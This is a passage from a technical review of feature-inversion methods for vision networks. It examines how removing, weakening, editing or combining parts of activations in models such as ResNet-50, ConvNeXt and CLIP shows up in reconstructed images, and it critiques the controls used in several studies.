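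This doesn't directly apply to ResNet-50 or ConvNeXt. The reversible network has to keep every detail of the picture until pooling, including details that don't affect the label. An ordinary classifier can discard those details, so more images match a given mixture, and one of those images may be a clean photograph. The reversible network's inverse is also very sensitive to small errors. Around a typical photograph, 1,000 of the roughly 150,000 directions account for 80% of the network's response to small changes, so a small error along a direction with a weak response can become strong noise in the pixels.

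## What does part of an activation depict on its own?

Besides mixing in content from a second picture, a researcher can remove content from a single picture's features. Suppose the features are the sum of three parts, φ = φ₁ + φ₂ + φ₃. The researcher can isolate φ₁ by inverting it alone, delete it by inverting φ₂ + φ₃, or weaken it by inverting 0.25φ₁ + φ₂ + φ₃. If φ₁ represents a bird, isolating it should produce a bird in no particular surroundings, and deleting it should produce the surroundings without the bird.

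### Why deleting a part differs from isolating it

If an inversion method g were linear, the two tests would be equivalent, because

g(φ) − g(φ₂ + φ₃) = g(φ₁).

If inversion were linear, deleting φ₁ would remove from the picture exactly what φ₁ depicts alone. Real inversion methods aren't linear, so the two tests answer different questions. Inverting φ₁ alone shows what it is enough to produce, and deleting it shows what the other parts can't replace. If φ₁ and φ₂ both encode that the bird is blue, deleting φ₁ may leave a blue bird, although φ₁ alone would also produce something blue. If φ₁ encodes only that the object has stripes, deleting it could turn a zebra into a horse, but inverting it alone gives whatever striped thing the image prior favours.

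The edits also differ in how far they move the features from those of a real photograph. In the table, the three parts are assumed to be equal in length and at right angles to each other.

| Edit to one part | Length compared with the original | Cosine with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate it | 58% | 0.58 |
| Delete it | 82% | 0.82 |
| Weaken it to 25% | 83% | 0.90 |
| Strengthen it to 175% | 130% | 0.96 |

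Isolation changes the features the most, so the image depends most on the prior, and the decoder is most likely to receive features outside its training range. Weakening changes the direction less than deletion but also has a smaller effect.

### Weakening one concept with FeatInv

Researchers who study language models sometimes strengthen or weaken a concept in a model's activations and see how the text changes. A classifier outputs only labels, so Neukirch and colleagues look at the inverted image instead. Their procedure, FeatInv-Viz, produced the indigo bunting pictures.

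The parts come from multi-dimensional concept discovery, a method that describes each concept as a subspace of the feature space. It splits the vector at every position of the feature map into one component per concept and a remainder at right angles to all of them. The components add up exactly to the original vector. To test concept c, Neukirch and colleagues multiply its component by 0.25 at every position and leave the rest alone:

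φ′ = φ − 0.75φ_c.

They invert φ and φ′ with the same random seed, so both images start from the same noise. At each pixel, they compute the distance between the two colours,

Δ = √((R − R′)² + (G − G′)² + (B − B′)²).

They repeat this with five seeds and keep the median of the five distances at each pixel, so a change has to appear in at least three pairs to count. If a pixel's distances are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 40, the median is 4, and a twig that moved in only one pair doesn't show up.

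For four photographs of indigo buntings, the maps from the sky, bird and branch subspaces each highlighted the matching part of the picture. The maps have 256 × 256 pixels, so they follow outlines much more finely than maps made the usual way, by enlarging a coarse grid of the component's size at each position.

The edit itself explains part of this result, even though it looks like what a compositional feature space would produce. Where the "sky" component is close to zero, multiplying it by 0.25 changes almost nothing. The edit is therefore concentrated where that component is large, and FeatInv's upsampling tends to keep its effects there. A map that highlights the sky mainly confirms that the component is large in the sky. It doesn't show that the component means "sky", since shrinking the whole feature vector at the same positions might produce a similar map. The published maps also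 treat every pixel below 0.33 on their normalised scale as unaffected, which could hide a moderate change to the bird.

The maps also show where the image changed but not what it changed into. If the sky became paler, the component may have encoded its colour, and if leaves replaced it, the component may have encoded the kind of surface. Telling which happened requires looking at the pairs of images. Re-encoding them would also test the edit. If it succeeded, the "sky" component should fall to about a quarter of its size while the other components stay the same.

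Neukirch and colleagues found that strengthening concepts worked less well than weakening them, which they attribute to the strengthened vectors being too long for FeatInv. The table also fits this explanation. Strengthening a part to 175% turns the vector less than weakening it to 25% does, but makes the vector 30% longer than the original. If direction were the main problem, strengthening should have worked better than weakening.

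### The five largest class scores

A decade earlier, Dosovitskiy and Brox had inverted parts of AlexNet's class scores. They gave their decoder three versions of the 1,000 scores for each picture: all of them, only the five largest with the rest set to zero, and all except the five largest. Removing the five largest scores did little damage, but keeping only those five lost most of the information about the picture. They concluded from this that most of the information lies in the small scores.

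The comparison is uneven because one version erases five scores and the other erases 995. Keeping five random scores instead of the top five would show whether the top five are unusually uninformative or whether five scores are too few. The decoder was also never trained on a list with 995 zeros, while a list with five zeros is close to an ordinary one.

Misclassified photographs provide a fairer test, because their scores come from real images. *Understanding invariance via feedforward inversion of discriminatively trained classifiers* shows that a generator reconstructed such photographs about as faithfully as correctly classified ones, even though the highest score belonged to the wrong class. This supports Dosovitskiy and Brox's conclusion without relying on zeroed scores. However, when the researchers slightly altered a photograph of a fire engine to fool an ordinary ResNet-152, the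 vehicle in the reconstruction changed colour and shape and no longer looked like a fire engine.

Even a part of the scores that can't affect the label can depict something. The same researchers added a constant to every score, which leaves the probabilities unchanged because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. With a robust classifier, this shift still changed the contrast and sharpness of the reconstruction, and in one hockey scene larger shifts merged three players into one. To check that the effect didn't come only from the generator, the researchers brightened the original photographs and found that the classifier's scores shifted with the brightness.

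Dosovitskiy and Brox also activated a single channel and set all the others to zero. In the last layer, where each channel stands for a class such as "bell pepper", the resulting images looked more like an average of all pictures of the class than a typical member of it, and some were hard to interpret. Their decoder returns averages by design, so we can learn little about AlexNet from the blur.

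In AlexNet's first two fully connected layers, removing a random half of the channels made the reconstructions substantially worse, but removing the weakest half of the active ones did little harm. The remaining active channels were all set to one fixed value, so only the pattern of activity was left. A channel's strength in these layers may therefore indicate how important it is for the picture, even though its exact value hardly matters.

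### Sending one channel back through the network

In newer networks, by contrast, inverting a single channel from a late layer produces nearly the whole scene, as Shu (2026) found in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*. "Adjoint" refers to the network's derivatives, which the method uses in reverse. Like the source-grounded inversion described earlier, it starts from the activations recorded for the original picture and works backwards.

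The method keeps one channel of the chosen layer, with its values at all positions, and sets the other channels to zero. This is the seed. Backpropagation then carries the seed towards the pixels, multiplying it at each stage by the derivatives of that stage for this particular picture. Without further corrections, the result is

V_c = Σ h_c(q) ∇h_c(q),

where h_c(q) is the channel's activation at position q and ∇h_c(q) describes how that activation responds to each pixel.

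This isn't yet an inversion. Suppose a picture has two pixels with brightness x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, and a channel computes 2x₁ + x₂. Its activation is 5 and its derivatives are 2 and 1, so the formula gives (10, 5). The first pixel is darker in the picture but comes out brighter because the channel is more sensitive to it. In a real network, the raw result looks like noise, partly because layers that shrink the grid leave regular gaps in the backward pass.

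Shu corrects the signal between stages and again at the pixels. Each correction takes one channel of the backward signal, subtracts its mean, divides by its spread, multiplies by a learned number γ and adds a learned number β. Only γ and β are trained, and they are the same for every picture and position. The full reconstruction is a weighted sum of the single-channel images, with larger weights for more active channels. Training adjusts γ and β to make this sum resemble the original photograph.

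On ImageNet, Shu's adjoint inversion produced reconstructions from ResNet-50 with a structural similarity of 0.417 to the originals, where 1 means identical. A decoder of the kind Dosovitskiy and Brox used reached 0.159, and the uncorrected signal reached 0.048. The comparison gives Shu's method an advantage, because the decoder receives only the features, while adjoint inversion also uses derivatives computed from the original photograph.

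The single-channel images contain the main object, its surroundings and the overall layout, whether the channel is strongly or weakly active. They differ in colour, texture and the relative brightness of regions. Shu calls this "shared-scene superposition", which is different from storing more concepts than there are dimensions. He also calls it "holographic" because each piece seems to contain the whole.

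### How the shared scene cancels

Shu then combined the single-channel images using the classifier's weights for a class. In convolutional networks, the channels with positive weights and those with negative weights each gave an image with both foreground and background. When he added the two images, most of the background disappeared.

He measured this by the share of the image's energy, meaning its summed squared pixel values, that falls on the object. For ConvNeXt on photographs of birds, the share was 0.425 for both the positive and the negative image, and 0.722 for their sum. Objects covered roughly 40 to 55% of the pictures in his datasets, so 0.425 is about what evenly spread energy would give.

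His explanation is that each single-channel image is a multiple of a common scene B plus a small remainder of its own. Take two channels with

V₁ = 5B + f and V₂ = 5B − f,

where f is a faint image of the bird. If B and f have the same energy and don't overlap, B accounts for 25/26 of the energy in each image, or 96%, so both look like the whole scene. If the class has a weight of 1 for one channel and −1 for the other, the result is

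V₁ − V₂ = 2f,

and only the bird remains. The weights don't have to balance perfectly. With weights of 1 and −0.8, the result is B + 1.8f, in which the scene's share of the energy has dropped from 96% to 24%.

Shu tested this by calculating how much of the energy in a picture's single-channel images comes from one common image. This leading-mode share averaged 77.4% for ConvNeXt on birds and 95.9% for ResNet-50 on cats and dogs. In randomised comparisons, such as those with shuffled pixels, it was at most 15.2% and 19.7%, respectively. Subtracting the average single-channel image reduced the shares to 13.4% and 24.1%. For the birds, that is no higher than in the randomised comparisons, so the common scene accounts for almost all the shared structure.

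Shu gives a much lower figure, 20.9%, for a version of the calculation that combines many pictures before computing a common component. This is puzzling because the effect of subtracting the average implies that the common scene is about equally strong in every channel, so combining the pictures first should hardly lower the share.

The background cancels in the class image, but that doesn't mean it cancels in the class score. The score is the sum of wᵢhᵢ, each channel's weight times its activation. The class image is the sum of wᵢVᵢ, and the corrections give all the channel images Vᵢ about the same contrast. If two channels have the same weight but activations of 10 and 0.01, the first contributes a thousand times as much to the score but about the same amount to the image. The sum also doesn't show that the features themselves are additive, because Shu's method would build the class image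 by adding channel images for any network.

### Does the scene belong to the channel?

The whole scene in a single-channel image could come from the channel's activations, the derivatives that carry them back, or the way Shu trained the corrections. A count of the values suggests that the derivatives matter a lot. In ConvNeXt's last stage, one channel has only 7 × 7 = 49 values for the whole picture. These set how strongly each position contributes, but they are too few to specify the outline of a bird in an image with tens of thousands of pixels. The corrections can't specify it either, because they are the same for every picture. The fine detail must come from the derivatives, which depend on the whole picture and which all the channels share.

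In an extreme case where the last backward step multiplied any incoming signal by the outlines of the original picture, every channel, and even random noise, would appear to depict the scene.

Mahendran and Vedaldi, in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, found a similar result in AlexNet. They compared three methods, including plain backpropagation, for sending a signal back from a chosen channel to produce an image. They kept the record of the forward pass fixed, which consists of the ReLUs that were active and the positions that the pooling layers selected. They then started the signal from a random channel instead of the most active one, and then from a random mixture of all channels. The images barely changed, especially for deep layers. They concluded that such images mostly reflect the recorded forward pass and are a poor guide to what a single channel represents.

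*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion by mathematical analysis. It argues that two methods that also apply a ReLU to the backward signal partially recover the input image instead of showing what matters for the decision. Shu's method doesn't use this extra ReLU, so the theory doesn't apply to it directly. Mahendran and Vedaldi's experiment is more relevant because it includes plain backpropagation.

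Their results also suggest another explanation for Shu's foreground effect. In AlexNet, plain backpropagation from the class scores highlighted the main object whichever class they selected. If Shu's derivatives favour the object in the same way, removing the common scene may reveal the object for almost any set of balanced weights. Repeating the calculation with a wrong class's weights, or with the right class's weights shuffled among the channels, would show whether the effect depends on what the classifier has learned about the class.

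The training objective probably contributes too. At each training step, Shu draws only eight channels, and more active channels are more likely to be among them. If a few randomly chosen channels have to reproduce the whole photograph, it helps if each of them shows the whole photograph. For a squared error and a plain average of eight images, the expected loss is

‖X − V̄‖² + (1/8) × the variance between the channel images,

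where X is the photograph and V̄ is the average channel image. The second term directly penalises differences between channels. Shu uses absolute instead of squared errors, but these should create a similar pressure.

Shu's controls separate some of these influences. The energy of the single-channel images was spread almost as widely without training as with it, at 0.869 compared with 0.894 on a scale where 1 is perfectly even. The reconstruction showed a recognisable scene only after training, with a structural similarity of 0.378 compared with 0.014 without it.

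In another control, Shu added a mild penalty for spreading energy widely across a channel's image. For the bird photographs, the spread fell to 0.739 and reconstruction similarity improved to 0.472. How much of the scene a single channel seems to depict therefore depends partly on training choices.

These controls show that the common scene is not a statistical accident and that it appears only when the corrections are trained. They don't show that the scene comes from the channels. Shu does not report two further tests. The first would check the channels' role by sending random values, or a channel's activations from a different photograph, back through the same derivatives. If the scene still appeared, the channel would not be its source. The second would randomise the classifier's weights and train new corrections, to show how much the scene depends on what the network has learned.

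### Removing the channels themselves

The best evidence that single-channel images contain something specific to the channel comes from changing the network's activations. Shu marked the tail in one photograph of a Birman cat and ranked the channels by how much of the energy in each channel's image fell on the tail. He then set channels to zero in that order for all the Birman test photographs and recorded the probability of the correct breed.

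| Channels removed | Highest-ranked first | Random order | Lowest-ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 70% | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

The order makes a difference, so the single-channel images aren't all interchangeable. A ranking from one photograph also worked for other photographs of the breed, so it reflects a property of the channels that isn't specific to that photograph's derivatives.

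That property may have little to do with tails. Channels whose images emphasise the tail may emphasise the whole cat, and removing them would hurt recognition for that reason. Ranking the channels by the head or by a patch of carpet would help separate these explanations, as would testing on photographs in which the tail isn't visible. The experiment also covers only one breed and one marked region.

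It does illustrate why deleting channels can fail to reveal information they contain. After 70% of the channels are deleted in random order, the probability of the right breed is still 0.83. In another test, Shu kept a random tenth of ConvNeXt's final channels and trained a new readout on them. Accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, fell only from 88.2% to 87.5%. So information about the class is spread over many channels, and this result doesn't depend on any inverted image. But it doesn't show that each channel contains the whole scene, because telling 100 classes apart requires much less information than reconstructing the picture.

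Shu also adapted adjoint inversion to a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, and tested it on 185 photographs of cats and dogs. The foreground effect did not appear. The image that combined positive and negative weights did not have a higher share of its energy on the object than both partial images, so the cancellation account may apply only to convolutional networks. But the reconstructions were poor (their average correlation with the originals was 0.217), so the method may have missed the effect.

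### Pictures of excitation and inhibition

Positive and negative contributions can also cancel inside the network. Suppose a channel receives activations of 3 and 2 from the previous layer, with weights of 2 and −3. The contributions are 6 and −6, so the channel is zero, as it would be for a blank picture. Inverting that zero can't show that two strong signals cancelled.

Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, invert the positive and negative contributions to a channel separately. For a given photograph, they multiply each activation in an earlier layer by the derivative of the chosen channel with respect to that activation. They split the resulting contributions into a positive and a negative part. They then search for one image whose activations in the earlier layer point in the direction of the positive part, and another for the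 negative part. The search can start from noise or from the photograph.

The split makes sense only if the contributions add up to the channel's actual value. Hamblin and colleagues tested this for 20 class scores in several networks. The sum correlated almost perfectly with the true score at most internal layers, but much less strongly at the pixels, so they split activations inside the network and used the search to turn each part into an image.

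One of their examples is a channel in InceptionV1 that responds to curves in a particular orientation. In some photographs, one curve excites the channel while a curve elsewhere inhibits it, and a heat map is enough to show both. In others, excitation and inhibition come from the same place through different channels of the earlier layer. A heat map then marks only a single spot, but the two inverted images can show what excites the channel and what inhibits it.

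Unlike Shu's class images, these pictures are based on contributions that include the real activations, so the cancellation is part of the network's own computation. A search that starts from noise also recalculates the derivatives at every step and doesn't inherit the original photograph's outlines through them. Mahendran and Vedaldi give this as a reason why searches from noise avoid the problem they found. The target still comes from the photograph, and neither half necessarily matches the features of any natural image.

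A channel's activation can have a large positive part and a large negative part even when the photograph contains nothing relevant to the channel. Hamblin and colleagues show this with small networks trained to compute the absolute values of six numbers. With 12 hidden units, a network can compute them exactly, and each input affects only its own output. With 10, 8 or 6 units, the network has to use superposition, representing more concepts than it has dimensions. Inputs then also excite and inhibit unrelated outputs, and the inhibition keeps those outputs from responding.

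The researchers looked for signs of superposition in 20 random channels per layer of InceptionV1. The photographs that activated each channel most were nearly all different from those for other channels. But in deeper layers, the channels increasingly shared the photographs with the largest positive and negative contributions, as one would expect if unrelated concepts interfered with many channels at once. This overlap doesn't prove superposition, because photographs that strongly activate the earlier layer as a whole could also produce it. For deep layers, one should therefore use the same photograph to invert the inhibiting part for several unrelated channels. If the resulting images look alike, they probably don't show what inhibits any one channel.

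## Can a concept be added or changed by a simple operation on features?

Besides removing part of an activation, one can try to change or add a concept, for example by turning the features of a white car into those of a blue one. If a simple operation does this for every car, the features represent colour in a regular way. The implications for composition depend on the operation.

### Offsets, linear maps and nonlinear maps

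The simplest operation adds a fixed vector δ, called an offset, to the features of every picture:

φ′ = φ + δ.

In an additive space, adding the offset u(red) − u(blue) to the features of any blue shape gives the features of the same shape in red. Conversely, if one offset changes the colour correctly whatever else is in the picture, colour contributes additively. In the idealised setting of Uselis and colleagues, if a linear readout with weights w gives −1 for blue and +1 for red, the offset is 2w/‖w‖².

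A linear map multiplies the features by a matrix and adds a constant vector:

φ′ = Wφ + b.

The change now depends on the original features, so a linear map can succeed where an offset fails. For the four non-additive coloured shapes, for example, no single offset turns blue into red, but the linear map

(x, y) → (x + 2y + 1, 3y)

turns the blue circle (0, 0) into the red circle (1, 0) and the blue square (0, 1) into the red square (3, 3). A successful linear map is therefore weaker evidence of composition than a successful offset. With 1,024 channels, a linear map can send up to 1,025 independent vectors to any targets at all, so one has to test it on pictures, and ideally on combinations, that it wasn't trained on.

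A nonlinear map that uses features from the whole image could, in principle, reconstruct the photograph, repaint the car and compute the features again. Its success therefore shows only that the features contain enough information to predict the edit, but its accuracy gives an upper bound against which to compare simpler maps.

### Edits to cars, birds and bedrooms

Krey and colleagues compared these operations on photographs of cars, birds and bedrooms. Some edits were simple, such as rotating the picture, shifting its hues, converting it to greyscale or covering a square with a solid colour. For the others, they used Qwen-Image-Edit, an image editor that follows written instructions. With it, they painted cars blue, turned wheel rims red, switched on headlights, removed side mirrors and added police lights. They gave birds blue plumage or an open beak. In the bedrooms, they recoloured the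 bedding, turned on lamps, rumpled the bed or put a teddy bear on it.

For each edit, the researchers trained a map to predict a network's features for the edited photographs from its features for the originals. They did this at three depths of the classifiers ConvNeXt and SwinV2 and of the encoder DINOv3. They then applied the map to the features of new photographs and inverted the results with FeatInv.

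The simplest of the four main maps was one linear map applied at every position, which computes each new vector only from the old vector at the same position. The others were a small nonlinear network that also works on one position at a time, a convolutional network that uses neighbouring positions as well, and a transformer that uses the whole feature map. For rotations and mirror images, the researchers first moved the vectors to their new positions, so the map only had to learn how each vector changes.

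The shared linear map was often nearly as good as the transformer. It handled greyscale and hue shifts at almost every depth, and it could change the colour of a car's body or rims without recolouring the rest of the picture. Edits to headlights and lamps worked better in later layers. Results for DINOv3 varied more, and some of its pictures became dim or changed colour in the wrong places.

Adding objects was among the hardest tasks, and it worked reliably mainly in the deepest layers of ConvNeXt and SwinV2. The teddy bear usually appeared in the right place and colour, but neither the linear map nor the transformer consistently gave it the right shape. A vector in the middle of the bed may contain enough context to show that the bear belongs there, but each vector would also have to determine which part of the bear to add. Solid squares were also difficult for the linear map. Their positions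 are fixed and unrelated to what the picture shows, so a map that treats all positions alike has little information about where to put them, and its failure is weak evidence about how the network combines concepts.

An edit should also leave everything else unchanged. To test this, Krey and colleagues trained new readouts on ConvNeXt and SwinV2 to distinguish 196 car models. Replacing the features of the edited photographs with predicted features did not significantly change the readouts' accuracy, so the predicted changes of colour or headlights preserved information about the car model.

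### How good is the linear map?

Krey and colleagues found that the linear map came closer to the nonlinear ones in deeper layers of the two classifiers. Part of this trend may come from the design of the nonlinear maps. At the deepest of the three stages, each vector has 1,024 channels, but the nonlinear maps' hidden layers have only 512. Unless the maps have a shortcut around these layers, which the researchers don't mention, they can't copy their input exactly. This problem doesn't arise at the earliest stage, where vectors have 256 channels.

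The pixel errors fit this explanation. The transformer gave the best results overall, but at the deepest stage the linear map had a lower pixel error than the transformer in 14 of 16 comparisons (two classifiers, two sets of photographs and four groups of edits). A wider transformer would give a better estimate of the best achievable results.

A map can also score well by leaving the features almost unchanged. Suppose a feature vector has length 10 and the edit adds a vector of length 2 at a right angle to it. The original vector already has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the target. Krey and colleagues therefore also compared the changes themselves, by subtracting the original features from both the predicted and the target features. In ConvNeXt's deepest stage, the predicted and true changes had average cosine similarities of about 0.82 to 0.87 for edits such as rotation and greyscale,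 but much lower ones for masking and object removal. Both the linear map and the transformer underestimated large changes, predicting only about three quarters of a unit for each extra unit of true change.

Krey and colleagues also used a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, to judge whether each edit had succeeded. Its instructions were lenient. For the teddy bear edit, any compact blob on the bed that might be an added object counted as a success. Some of the successful edits therefore only roughly match their names.

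### Why an offset fails

The researchers also tried adding a single learned offset at every position, but this failed for several kinds of edit. An additive space would give the same result, so the failure is not evidence against additive features. Painting a car blue requires adding u(blue) − u(old colour), which differs between a red car and a white one. It must also be added only where the car is, or the sky and the road will change too.

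A linear map can solve both problems. It can remove whatever colour is present, and it can add blue in proportion to how strongly a vector indicates "car body":

φ′ = φ − (colour part of φ) + (w · φ) u(blue),

where w · φ is about 1 on the body and 0 elsewhere. A fairer test of an offset would use cars that all start with the same colour, and add the vector only inside their outlines. If the same vector worked for vans and sports cars, that would be good evidence of additivity.

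Krey and colleagues trained separate maps for blue cars, blue birds and blue bedding, so one could also test whether "blue" is the same concept for different objects by applying the car map to a bird. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) addresses the related question of whether the linear direction for a concept holds across visually unrelated kinds of image. It finds "fragmented linearity" in vision encoders, although newer encoders come closer to having one direction for all kinds.

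Other variants of the linear map show which of its properties matter. A map restricted to rotations and reflections worked well on some photographs and failed completely on others with the same edit. The failures make sense for painting, because rotations and reflections are reversible, while painting every car blue erases the old colour. Separate linear maps for each position could make the edits, but neighbouring parts of the picture no longer fitted together well. A linear map shared across positions and calculated by ridge regression did about as well as the one trained step by step.

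### What the leading components carry

Krey and colleagues split the matrix W into simpler pieces by singular value decomposition:

W = σ₁p₁q₁ᵀ + σ₂p₂q₂ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how much of the input lies along a direction qᵢ and adds a corresponding amount of pᵢ to the output. The researchers kept only the pieces with the largest singular values σᵢ, applied this reduced map to the deepest ConvNeXt features and inverted the result.

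The edit was often visible with the smallest number of pieces they tested. Adding more pieces mainly restored details of the car and the background, and sometimes weakened the edit. They conclude that the leading pieces produce the main visible edit, but don't claim that each piece is a separate concept.

This result may have a simpler explanation. W has to produce the entire edited picture, including everything that stays the same, and every target picture for the "blue car" map contains a blue car. The leading pieces could therefore produce something like an average blue car, whatever car goes in. Decomposing W − I, where I is the matrix that leaves features unchanged, would test more directly whether an edit is simple, because it isolates the change. If an edit only adds u(blue) in proportion to w · φ, then W − I consists of a single piece, even though W needs many.

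### Random edits of the same size

As a control, Krey and colleagues measured how far each learned map moved the features, then moved them half, exactly or twice that distance in a random direction. For ConvNeXt, the learned edits gave better reconstructions than random edits of all three sizes. For SwinV2 and DINOv3, random edits of half the size did as well as the learned edits or slightly better, but random edits of equal or double size did worse.

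The direction of a learned edit therefore matters. A stricter control would apply the map for a different edit, rescaled to the same size, because the result would probably still resemble the features of a real photograph.

Krey and colleagues claim only that a shared linear map is often enough to predict the features of an edited photograph. This doesn't establish that the feature space itself is linear, because a curved set of features can look flat within the range that the photographs cover. Krey and colleagues also say it is unclear how much of the learned edits' advantage comes from the maps and how much from FeatInv.

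### Applying two edits in a row

If edits correspond to parts that combine, applying one map after another should work. Krey and colleagues tried this and inverted the resulting features into images. Colour changes and edits to objects generally worked in sequence. When two edits, such as headlights and a solid square, affected the same region, both usually appeared but some detail was lost. Combining rotations or mirror images with solid squares often distorted the picture.

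The most interesting example is a bedroom that was rotated by 90 degrees before its bedding was turned blue. The bedding map worked even though its training data included no rotated rooms. By contrast, the training data for a headlight map probably included some blue cars, so its success on a car that another map has turned blue is less surprising.

To test longer sequences, the researchers trained a linear map to shift all hues by 10 degrees and applied it 36 times, which should restore the original colours. Every sequence failed at some point. They attribute this to accumulated errors and gaps in the range of hues seen in training. Even small errors would be enough, since if each step weakened the colour by 3%, only a third of it would remain after 36 steps.

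These sequences are example pictures judged by eye, and a stricter test wouldn't need inversion at all. Let A be the map for one edit and B the map for another. One would edit a photograph both ways, compute its features φ_both, and compare them with BAφ, the result of applying A and then B to the original features:

error = ‖BAφ − φ_both‖ / ‖φ_both − φ‖.

An error of 0 would be perfect, and an error of 1 would be no better than leaving the features unchanged. For comparison, one should calculate the errors for Aφ alone, Bφ alone, and a single map trained directly on the double edit.

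One can then compare ABφ with BAφ. Painting a car blue and switching on its headlights should give the same result in either order, but the order of other edits should matter. For example, painting a car blue and then converting the picture to greyscale gives a grey car, while the reverse order gives a blue car in a grey scene. The maps pass this test if the order matters in feature space exactly when it matters in the picture. Offsets would fail it, because adding two vectors gives the same sum in either order. The image editor may also change small details differently each time, so one needs to know how much φ_both itself varies with the order.

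Even passing this test wouldn't prove that the features are additive. In the four-shape example, a second linear map, (x, y) → (3x, 2x + y + 1), turns circles into squares. Applying both this map and the colour map to the blue circle, in either order, gives the red square at (3, 3). To rule out such cases, one would train the colour map only on circles and then apply it to squares. The simplest map to learn from the circles is the offset (1, 0), which doesn't take the blue square to the red one.

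### Swapping colours in vision encoders

The clearest case of a simple operation comes from encoders. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov and colleagues swapped the red and blue values of every pixel in 1,024 photographs. They looked for a matrix Q that turns each photograph's feature vector in the encoder SigLIP2 into the vector for the altered photograph. They required Q to preserve lengths and angles and to be its own inverse, since swapping the colours twice restores the original photograph.

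For new photographs, the decoder produced nearly the same image from Qφ as from the features of the colour-swapped photograph. The decoder was trained only on features of unaltered pictures, so it hadn't learned the swap itself.

A matrix with these properties splits every feature vector into a part it leaves unchanged and a part whose sign it reverses. Swapping the red and blue values of a pixel does the same. If red is 0.8 and blue is 0.2, the swap leaves their sum at 1 but changes their difference from 0.6 to −0.6. When the researchers fitted an ordinary linear map without either requirement, it still mostly preserved or reversed directions, so the requirements didn't create this structure.

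However, raw pixels would pass the same test, because swapping two colours is a linear operation on pixel values. The result shows that the encoder preserves colour in a regular form, but not that it represents objects as combinations of concepts.

In a second experiment, the researchers reduced the blue value of each pixel by 10%. A linear map again reproduced the effect, and applying it 12 times removed most of the blue, as expected (0.9¹² is about 0.28). This is easier than going round the hue circle, because errors in the blue part shrink along with it, whereas a hue shift has to keep the colour at full strength.

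Adding colour to greyscale photographs is more informative, since a grey pixel doesn't show what colour it should be. A linear map on the features still gave plausible colours to skin, grass, trees and sky. It presumably works by detecting that a vector represents sky, for example, and adding blue. It was reliable only for things with a typical colour, as expected, since a greyscale photo doesn't show whether a car is red or green. The later version of the work, *Feature Inversion as a Lens on Vision Encoders*, also used a vision-language model to confirm that the colour swaps changed the colours of things in the reconstructions.

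### Searching for pictures of combined concepts

Another approach is to specify a combination and search for a picture that matches it. Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, did this with text prompts. Starting from noise, they looked for an image x that maximises

cos(V(x), T(p)),

where V is CLIP's image network, T its text network and p the prompt. They added penalties for rough and bright images, and randomly shifted, rotated and recoloured the image at every step so that the match would not depend on fragile pixel patterns.

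The prompt "panda mad scientist mixing sparkling chemicals" produced a recognisable picture of this scene. The method used no image generator that could have supplied the panda or the laboratory, so the visible content must come largely from CLIP. But the text network had already combined the words into one vector, so the experiment doesn't show that adding the features for "panda" and "scientist" combines the two concepts. One could test this by inverting the sum of their separate vectors and comparing the image with the one produced from the whole phrase.

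The parts also don't always combine correctly. The prompt "A big dog chasing a small kitten" produced an image of a big kitten chasing a small dog. CLIP also adds things that the prompt doesn't mention. For "a successful student in university", a second CLIP model classified 98 of 100 inverted images as showing a man. Kazemi and colleagues caution that such behaviour may not appear when people use CLIP in the normal way.

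More recent methods produce better pictures, but it's harder to tell where their content comes from. D'Orazio, Briglia and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder*, start from a blurred photograph whose caption resembles the prompt and keep the result's features close to those of similar photographs. They also rotate the text vector towards the region where CLIP places pictures. Their method has an FID of 72.5, compared with 140.1 for the method of Kazemi and colleagues (lower is better). But for the prompt "Prague castle", some of the castle may come from the photographs the method uses. Jain and Stergiou (2025), in *MIMIC*, extend inversion to the internal features of vision-language models.

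In CLIP, as in ordinary classifiers, a search that adjusts a picture to match edited features can succeed without visibly changing the picture. A picture that looks unchanged therefore doesn't show that the edit had no effect. In *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space*, Asperti (2026) studied the directions along which a collection of paintings varies most in CLIP's feature space. Human and AI-generated paintings largely separate along these directions. In one case, Asperti moved an AI-generated painting from 0.03 to 0.43 along the main direction while changing no pixel value by more than 4.4% of the full range.

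An early example of combining concepts by search used channels instead of text. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes two channels in GoogLeNet, one that responds to black-and-white images and one that responds to mosaics. Searching for an image that strongly activates both produced a black-and-white mosaic. This shows that one picture can activate both channels, which would be possible even if the network's features weren't additive. *Feature Visualization* also questions whether channels are the right units, since some respond to unrelated things such as cats, foxes and cars. It leaves almost entirely open how to choose meaningful directions and whether particularly meaningful ones exist.

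## In what basis should the parts be read?

To weaken "sky" or add "blue", a researcher first has to decide which component of the features stands for sky and which direction stands for blue. This means choosing a feature basis, the set of elements used to read the features. Additivity can't determine the choice, because it remains after any invertible remixing of the channels. The candidates range from single channels to curved surfaces, and they differ in which edited features they would count as possible for a real picture.

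### Single channels

The simplest basis treats each channel as a concept. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues argued against it in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). In both a network trained on handwritten digits and AlexNet, they looked for the images with the highest value of φ(x) · v, where φ(x) is the feature vector of image x. When v picked out a single channel, the top images shared a property, such as a round stroke in the upper part of a digit, but they seemed to have just as much in common when v was a random direction. The researchers concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole and not in individual channels.

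Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the judgement by eye with a score and got the opposite result. They used a collection of images with labels, mostly pixel by pixel, for 1,197 concepts such as lamps, legs and colours. For each channel, they marked the region M where its activation was in the top 0.5%. They compared M with the region L of each concept across the whole collection:

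IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|.

The intersection over union of two regions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. A channel counted as a detector for its highest-scoring concept if that score was above 0.04.

The researchers then multiplied the 256 channels of an AlexNet layer by a random rotation matrix. A rotation is invertible, so it loses no information, but the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. The extended version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant drop in both networks tested.

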